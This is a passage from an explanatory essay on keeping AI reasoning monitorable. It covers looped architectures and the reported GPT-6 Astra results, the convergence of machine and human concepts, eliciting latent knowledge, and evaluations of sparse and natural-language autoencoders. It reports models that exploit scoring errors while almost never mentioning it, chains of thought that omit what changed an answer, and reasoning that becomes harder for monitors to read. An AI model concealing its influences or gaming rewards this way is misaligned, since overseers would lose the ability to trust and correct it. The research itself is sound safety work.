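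For oversight, the important quantity is *depth*, the number of consecutive calculations a model can do between tokens. Suppose a problem takes 40 calculations, each needing the result of the one before. A model that can do 10 between tokens has to write down three intermediate results before it can answer. If looping doubles its depth, it has to write down only one. Adding ordinary layers would have the same effect, so a model with 32 layers that loops twice isn't necessarily harder to monitor than one with 64 layers.

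But a developer may find it easier to increase the number of loops than the number of layers. One research model, trained mostly with 32 or fewer loops, could use 64. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the largest looped model in the academic literature uses only two loops. It is unclear whether large models would benefit from many more loops.

### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

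On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used looping, also known as recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

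OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Pachocki added that the ability to monitor written reasoning was declining, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, like Greenblatt, had co-written the 2025 paper that called this ability fragile.

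A limit on depth is reassuring, because Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But doubling the depth may considerably increase how much it can do without writing. In experiments cited in the essay on Astra, open models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, the figure is uncertain and looping probably helps less than adding layers.

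Greenblatt also objected that Pachocki's statement covered only the current setting. OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no retraining.

### What OpenAI measured

Two days after the first report, OpenAI released Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also scored lower. Those that saw only actions and answers scored higher, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

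Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. The gap remained in two sets of tests, where Astra gave a plausible argument for its answer without mentioning what had changed the answer. Ferreira and colleagues found the same problem with general questions.

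Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Astra is also better at controlling the form of its reasoning, for example by writing only in lowercase when told to. It followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a warning sign, because a chain of thought that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence about its behaviour. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

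OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it respects safety and security limits. OpenAI also said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

### Whether looping was the cause

Nobody has shown publicly why Astra became harder to monitor. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed that the model uses looping, and the timing of the report and the findings doesn't prove a connection.

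OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, although OpenAI is fairly sure that the training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It is still unclear why Astra writes less or can do more without writing, and OpenAI hasn't ruled out architecture as an explanation for either.

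OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps if their first stage of training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Both architecture and ordinary progress could therefore have contributed to Astra's results.

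Raschka favours the explanation that models write less as they become more capable, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, but Raschka doubts that Sol is much less interpretable as a result. However, OpenAI's tests show that shorter reasoning often leaves a monitor with less evidence, whatever made it shorter. If Raschka is right, avoiding loops would not keep models monitorable for long.

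Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the company still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. These similarities suggest a common cause, but these companies may have changed their architectures too.

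### An experiment that would measure the cost

A developer could train several models on the same data with the same amount of computation, and vary only how much computation each can do between tokens. One model might pass through its layers once per token, another twice and another eight times. The developer would then measure how well each model does with and without written reasoning, and how well monitors predict its behaviour from text, from activations and from both.

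Suppose the model without loops needs 130 units of computation to solve 80% of a set of problems, and monitors that read its reasoning score 0.7. A looped model solves as many with 100 units, but monitors that read its reasoning score only 0.5. Keeping the extra 0.2 would require 30% more computation. If a monitor that also read activations scored 0.7 for the looped model, that would support translation, at least for the behaviours in the test. No developer has published real figures of this kind for a leading model.

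The developer would have to train each version more than once, since chance differences between runs could hide a small effect. Researchers outside the large companies can already run part of the experiment, because some looped models are open. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's tests and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But results from small models may not apply to large ones.

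For the leading models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They also want figures on how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much better monitors do when they see the chain of thought as well as the actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed only some of these items, although every item had been disclosed by at least one of the three.

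## Whether machine concepts grow closer to human ones as models improve

The more reasoning models do in activations, the more people depend on tools that translate activations into words. Translation is easier if a model groups things much as people do, so it should get easier if models' concepts grow closer to human ones as models improve. If the two become less alike, people will have to learn more of the machine's concepts or rely more on checking its answers.

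### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect convergence. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Most details of any part of the world make no difference far away, so a short summary of that part is enough to predict its effects there. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but predicting when it will boil takes little more than its temperature and the power of the stove. The hypothesis holds that these summaries are usually the concepts people already use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth adds in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science couldn't work as it does unless the world could often be summarised like this.

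In a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a reader objected that useful summaries needn't be unique. Cooks and botanists, for example, classify tomatoes differently, and both classifications work. The reader thought competing schools in science count against uniqueness, but still hoped that a machine's concepts would include human ones. That would help a translator, although the machine might mostly use other concepts.

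### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best representation and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

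Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods teach a model to recognise which observations occur close together in time. With enough data, such a model makes the similarity of two observations, a and b, equal to

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

If boats and harbours occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8 plus a constant. Descriptions of the two occur together exactly as often as pictures of them, so an image model and a language model would learn the same similarities from separate data.

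Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They also acknowledge that specialised systems may do better with their own representations, and that some convergence may come from researchers deliberately building systems that resemble people.

### Comparing neighbours

The entries of two models' activation vectors don't correspond to each other, and the vectors may even have different lengths. Researchers therefore compare which items each model treats as similar. Huh and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of each item i in model A and in model B, and call these sets N_A(i) and N_B(i). The score is the average over all items of

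|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

Here is an invented example in which each model places five animals along a line:

| | Trout | Shark | Dolphin | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

With k = 2, the models give the same two neighbours for every animal except the dolphin, whose neighbours are the shark and the trout in the image model and the cow and the horse in the language model. The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. It is high partly because each animal has only four possible neighbours, so even random choices would score 0.5 on average.

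The score also does not measure distances. The cow's neighbours are the horse and the dolphin in both models, but the dolphin is six times as far away as the horse in the image model and only twice as far in the language model. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the mathematical argument implies that distances should agree too, so a high neighbour score supports only part of the hypothesis.

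Huh and colleagues used this score to compare 78 vision models and found that models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score never rose above 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for random neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

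### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, many measures give higher scores by chance when vectors have more dimensions. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while two with 50 layers each have 2,500.

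To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and calculated the scores again. If s is the original score and t is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. The correction lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

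*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study connected all the items in each model with the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links two models shared. In the animal example, both models produce the same four links, from trout to shark to dolphin to cow to horse, so they get the maximum score of 1. More capable models also agreed more on this measure.

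You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for 0.5 when τ = 1 and for almost nothing when τ = 0.01. The stricter they made this test, the less more capable models differed from weaker ones. Models therefore seem to be converging on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

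### Agreement on broad categories

The studies by Huh and by Gröger both used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that such a small collection can reveal only broad agreement. If it contains few cars, a vision model and a language model will both choose another car as the nearest neighbour of a car because nothing else is close. In a larger collection, the vision model may choose a car seen from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make.

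Koepke and colleagues tested this with one vision model and one language model, scoring the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 image–text pairs to 0.008 for 15 million, or less than one shared neighbour for every ten items. A larger collection makes the ten-neighbour test stricter, but two vision models or two language models still scored 0.35–0.62. When they instead let k grow to 1% of the collection, the score between the vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad groups but arrange the items within them differently.

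More detailed captions reduced the disagreement, but the benefit levelled off at 100–250 words. Newer language models did not clearly continue the upward trend in agreement with vision models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

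This is good evidence against full convergence between models of images and models of text. It is weaker evidence about whether either kind is getting closer to people, who learn from images, text and much else. Even perfect agreement between machines wouldn't settle that question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't show that two models represent the same things. For instance, a map of five towns and a chart of five friendships could have the same pattern of neighbours.

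### Comparisons with brains

Some evidence suggests that the features machines share with one another are also the ones they share with people. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks best matched human brain activity, as measured by functional MRI. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. The shared core is therefore small, which fits the finding that models agree mainly on broad categories.

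But greater accuracy doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to biological vision. Linsley, Serre and colleagues examined this in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), using Brain-Score, a standard benchmark of how well models predict activity in the visual cortex of non-human primates. Early networks such as AlexNet had predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, much better than models that neuroscientists built by hand. As later networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they became progressively worse at predicting that activity.

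Both results can be true if all these networks share a small set of features with the brain and the more accurate ones also rely on others. Neither study measured whether people could understand the networks. The second result is still evidence against the idea that better performance automatically produces more human-like representations.

### Robins, penguins and language models

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion weights. They used human judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments.

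The researchers first used k-means clustering to group each model's vectors for the items, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. They then checked whether the vectors for typical members, such as "robin", were closer to the vector for the category's name, "bird", than those for less typical members. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2. The models had learned roughly which things are birds, but their vectors carried little information about which birds are typical.

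Size didn't seem to help, since BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 on the categories, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger. However, Shani and colleagues compared vectors for single words, mostly without context, and could test only models whose internals are public. A model's answers might reflect typicality well even if the distances between its word vectors don't.

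They also measured how efficiently people and models compress the items, by adding two costs:

(bits needed to record each item's group) + (average squared distance from an item to its group's centre).

Sorting eight items into two equal groups takes 1 bit per item. Putting each item in its own group takes 3 bits per item but reduces the distances to zero. The combined total of bits and distances was always lower for the models' groups than for the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

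This comparison favours the models, because k-means minimises those same squared distances, whereas people never saw the vectors. Human categories would probably score worse even if they were equally efficient in people's own representations. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence that human and machine concepts differ.

### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also behave like people while using different concepts. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They had 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, and simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, an image classifier, from its activations. They then looked for a small set of properties that would explain each set of choices, and found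 68 for people and 70 for the network.

The two patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.55. But when two experts labelled the properties without knowing whether they came from people or the network, most of the human properties were about meaning, such as being an animal or a food. Many more of the network's properties were visual, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. People and the network often made the same choice based on different properties.

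Even properties that seemed to match human concepts could differ from them. One of the network's properties looked like "animal", but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. A translator that labelled it "animal" would usually be right but would mislead people about the cages. Hewitt and colleagues want new words to prevent this kind of mismatch.

VGG-16 is an old network, but four others also leaned towards visual properties. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. This suggests at least part of the difference depends on what a network learns from.

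### Retraining towards human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether training could reduce the gap. Because people's choices are expensive to collect, they first adjusted one large vision model to imitate choices from the same odd-one-out task. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of human choices on new examples, close to the 66.7% maximum that disagreement between people allows. They then used the teacher to generate judgements for a large number of new picture triplets, and retrained other vision models to reproduce them.

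The models were tested on a new set of human choices, before and after retraining. When the choices were among three broadly different things, such as an animal, a plant and a vehicle, the models matched 36–57% of people's majority choices before retraining and 66–69% afterwards. Guessing would match 33%. The retrained models could exceed the 62% agreement between people because a majority choice is easier to predict than one person's. Matches also generally increased for fine distinctions within a category, though by less. Retrained models were also more uncertain about the choices that took people longest.

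After the retraining, the models represented lizards, for example, as less like plants with similar colours and textures and more like other animals. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave four models a single labelled example of each class in ten collections of images, the retraining raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. On natural photos that classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

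The earlier gap was therefore at least partly due to training, and it could be reduced without a general loss of performance. But people had chosen the classes in these tests, such as birds, flowers and pets, so a human-like arrangement was likely to help. It might not help with a task for which people have no good categories. Matching people's choices also doesn't show that a model makes them for the same reasons, as VGG-16 demonstrates. To find out whether retraining makes models more readable, researchers would have to look for readable properties in them before and after.

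### The conjectured curve

Readability might also change direction as models improve. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 after long discussions with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes a curve with four parts:

1. Very simple models, such as weighted sums of a few measurements, are easy to read.
2. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions of them.
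3. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like people's.
4. Beyond human ability, their concepts are still clear but increasingly unfamiliar, so readability falls again.

Olah illustrates the rise in interpretability with InceptionV1, an image network that is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. These networks differ in design as well as ability, so one comparison can't establish a trend. Large language models still appear to store overlapping features, so more capacity hasn't removed the confusion there either. The new concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters fit the final fall in interpretability, but they don't show how readable AlphaZero was at earlier stages. Hubinger also suggests that this fall may depend on people interpreting models unaided, and that a person with help from AI might keep up.

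Chess would be a good place to test whether machine concepts grow closer to human ones as models improve, because ratings put people and programs on the same scale. Researchers could save versions of one program as it improves from beginner to far beyond any human player. They would extract features from each version by the same method, show players some positions where a feature is active, and ask them to predict whether it is active in new ones. Keeping the network's size fixed would separate the effect of playing strength from that of size. The researchers would also need to measure how much the features affect the program's moves, since a strong program might keep features that people can understand but hardly use them.

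If the conjecture is right, players' predictions should get worse after the simplest versions, improve until the versions reach roughly human strength, and then get worse again. If machine and human concepts simply converge, the predictions should keep improving or level off. Players of different strengths should take the same test. If grandmasters' predictions peaked at a higher-rated version than club players' did, the final decline would depend partly on what players already know, and teaching them more might delay it.

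## Whether a translation of a model's internals can be trusted

Even if a model's concepts are close to human ones, people still depend on the tool that puts them into words. A trained translator usually learns from examples with known answers, but people want to use it where nobody knows the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why doing well on the known answers may not be enough.

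### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would lead to video that looks good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. The problem of getting the predictor to report what it represents is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

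An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" For the training data, people label only the videos they are sure about. Two very different reporters would get perfect scores on these labels. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's representation and puts it in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

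| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | Photo with a visible edge | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, which people can't label correctly because the fake fools them. Adding a million more examples like the first three rows would still leave both reporters with perfect scores. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people are fooled in 10 of 1,000 training videos, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

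Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who deliberately tampers with the camera and then labels the video, which gives correct labels for tricks that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a very careful person who checks for every trick people know. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody has learned yet. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

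Some later proposals tried to detect human simulators by using extra tasks in which a model has to predict people's answers. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator with sufficiently scrambled workings could do badly on those tasks and so escape detection.

These arguments concern the worst case, since Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. The arguments don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Translating what the predictor already represents might be simpler than simulating a person, in which case training might produce a translator instead. But high scores on questions that people can answer don't distinguish a translator from a human simulator. This problem applies directly to activation oracles, which learn from questions with known answers.

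### Three experiments with people

Even a correct tool helps only if people understand its output. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find dictionary features easier to recognise than single neurons in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully.

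In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary feature and nine that didn't. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary features. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like a sparse autoencoder, describes activations as sums of a few directions.

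The first experiment had a flaw. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the contrasting ones all show dogs, a participant can pick the new fish without noticing that the feature responds to, say, scales. The researchers therefore chose contrasting images of similar subjects for the other two experiments.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary features |
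|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features did better every time. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, a score of 85.1% means they recognised it in about 70% of trials, and 76.2% means about 52%. Dictionary features were also easier to recognise in later layers, but the researchers found no significant trend for neurons.

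The choice of tool also affected how the networks compared. ResNet50 and VGG16 looked about equally readable when judged by single neurons, but ResNet50 looked more readable when judged by dictionary features. Its dictionary features were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which suggests more superposition, so testing single neurons may have hidden how recognisable its features were.

This is good evidence that dictionaries help people see what a group of images has in common. It doesn't show that people can predict what the network will do, and the images were the ones that activated each feature most strongly. A recognisable pattern can still mislead, as with the property of VGG-16 that looked like "animal" but was also strong for some cages.

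### Good scores for random features

A feature can also be easy to describe without being something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders for trained language models with those for models with random weights. In many settings, a language model's labels for the two sets of features scored about equally well. A random network still receives real text, so even without any learning its activations can reflect patterns in the words.

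In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In another test, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Neither readable labels nor good reconstruction therefore shows that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

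### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers that read a model's activations directly with classifiers that read a small selection of entries from the autoencoder's dictionary. They expected the dictionary to help most when there were few training examples, many wrong labels or a change in the data between training and testing.

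Adding the dictionary classifiers to five standard methods and choosing the most promising method for each task gave no consistent improvement. In a direct comparison, dictionary classifiers won on only 2.2% of the data sets. This rose to 19.6% when they could use every token instead of just the last, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

One entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The entry represented something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label described.

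Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on prompts with some *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and tested them on prompts with different ones. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Classifiers that used a few dictionary entries did almost as well on the familiar jailbreaks but worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped. The dictionary helped the team notice, however, that harmful and harmless prompts in their data had different formatting, which a probe could have exploited. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

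### The defence of sparse autoencoders

These tests all start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A probe can find headlines that express surprise if someone labels examples. A dictionary can list thousands of concepts, and a researcher can then pick out the ones associated with more clicks. Peng and colleagues also note that a dictionary can't contain more information than the activation it describes, so a probe that reads the activation directly has an advantage.

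This defence explains the negative results well, but it lowers the standard the tool has to meet. A list of possible causes is valuable even if many are wrong, as long as someone tests them before relying on them. With headlines, a researcher can test a possible cause by changing the wording and counting the clicks.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that cope better with new data, so their failure is weak evidence that the dictionary is wrong. Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where no labelled data can isolate the unwanted part of a model's reasoning. Suppose a program must tell nurses from professors, and all the nurses in its training data are women and all the professors are men. Those examples can't show whether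 the program relies on job or gender. A person who can read its features could remove the ones about gender without any new labels. Separating what a model believes from what it expects people to believe is the same kind of problem, so a good dictionary could help with that even if more labels can't.

Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words worked well on a task of this kind, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The case for using dictionaries this way still rests more on argument than on results.

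*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of features when superposition packs many features into few dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which compute a short description of each activation in a single step, failed in the paper's toy example as well, but *sparse coding*, which searches for a short description, recovered the features. Some of the autoencoders' disappointing results may therefore come from how they use a dictionary of features rather than from the idea of using one.

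### Rebuilding an activation from false claims

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that rebuilding an activation from a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description tests only whether the description is enough to identify the activation. A description can pass this test and still be partly false, just as "the dentist with the red bicycle" may be enough to identify a neighbour who is actually a vet.

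Researchers outside Anthropic showed that an NLA's descriptions can explain nearly as much of the variance even when far fewer of their claims are true. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a warm start on ordinary guesses, and the other on guesses that Claude had been told to make false. The descriptions explained 70% of the variance with the ordinary start and 68% with the false one. When Claude judged the claims against the text, 7.6% were true with the ordinary start and 0.7% with the false one.

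Training does remove some unhelpful text. In another version of the experiment, the researchers ended every guess with a call to destroy Carthage. The NLA stopped producing the sentence within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space and didn't help reconstruction. False claims can survive because they may still contain information that helps reconstruction. Both NLAs also tended to quote the last token correctly, and that part of the description seems to contribute most to reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and Anthropic's larger NLAs make many more true claims.

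*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested finer distinctions by using an NLA's reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The reconstructor picked the NLA's description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the NLA's description with one false claim edited in, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reconstructor also had the real activation for comparison, which a person wouldn't have.

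Two other papers propose remedies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks descriptions with a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, so the original pair gets no credit for using a private code. Lek and colleagues reward descriptions for distinguishing between ranges of possible activations instead of reconstructing a single one. This kept the descriptions just as useful for predicting behaviour and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

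People often want to know why a model did something, but a claim about that is harder to check than a claim about the text. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the right answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong answer in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. A language model then had to work out the cause of the mistake from an NLA's description. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA clearly helped.

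Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the behaviour. However, Ferreira and colleagues' monitors used activations to detect the use of hints. The activations may therefore sometimes contain the information even when the description omits it.

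### How often written reasoning mentions the real cause

A model's chain of thought is also an account of its processing, and it can leave out things that affected the answer. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting an error in the scoring. It learned to exploit the error more than 99% of the time, but in most settings less than 2% of its chains of thought mentioned this.

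Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This kind of contradiction occurred in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

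Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in one study and almost perfect in the other. The experiment with hints counts only cases where something outside the question changed the answer, which may be rare in ordinary use. The paired questions detect only biases strong enough to make a model contradict itself. Neither figure measures how much of a model's reasoning is faithful, and both come from models that are now old. The low rate for hints is more worrying for oversight, because a cheating model has been influenced by something it may not mention.

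### Expressive tools and testable claims

An NLA can invent details, which a probe can't, and its own internals are as hard to interpret as those of the model it describes. Some researchers conclude that people should trust a tool less the more complicated it is, and use a simpler one when it is good enough. They make an exception for complicated tools that have passed many tests, such as AlphaFold. But nobody has a collection of known answers about whether models are scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers, so tools for detecting scheming can't be tested this way and people have to judge them by their simplicity instead.

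One reply is that claims produced with a complicated tool can be easy to test, and that a simple tool can still lead to a false conclusion. Someone who examined the weights of a small language model found a part that detected "(" and made ")" more likely, and concluded that it matched brackets. A few test sentences showed that it responded only to the latest bracket and didn't track how many were open. An NLA, the more complicated tool, repeatedly described a user as Russian. This led researchers to training examples with mismatched languages, and anyone could check those examples.

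The reply is right about individual claims, but an expressive tool also produces far more claims. If a test wrongly passes 5% of false claims, about ten out of 200 false claims will appear to be confirmed. Users of such tools therefore need stricter tests, or a second test for claims that pass the first.

### Predicting what a change will do

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

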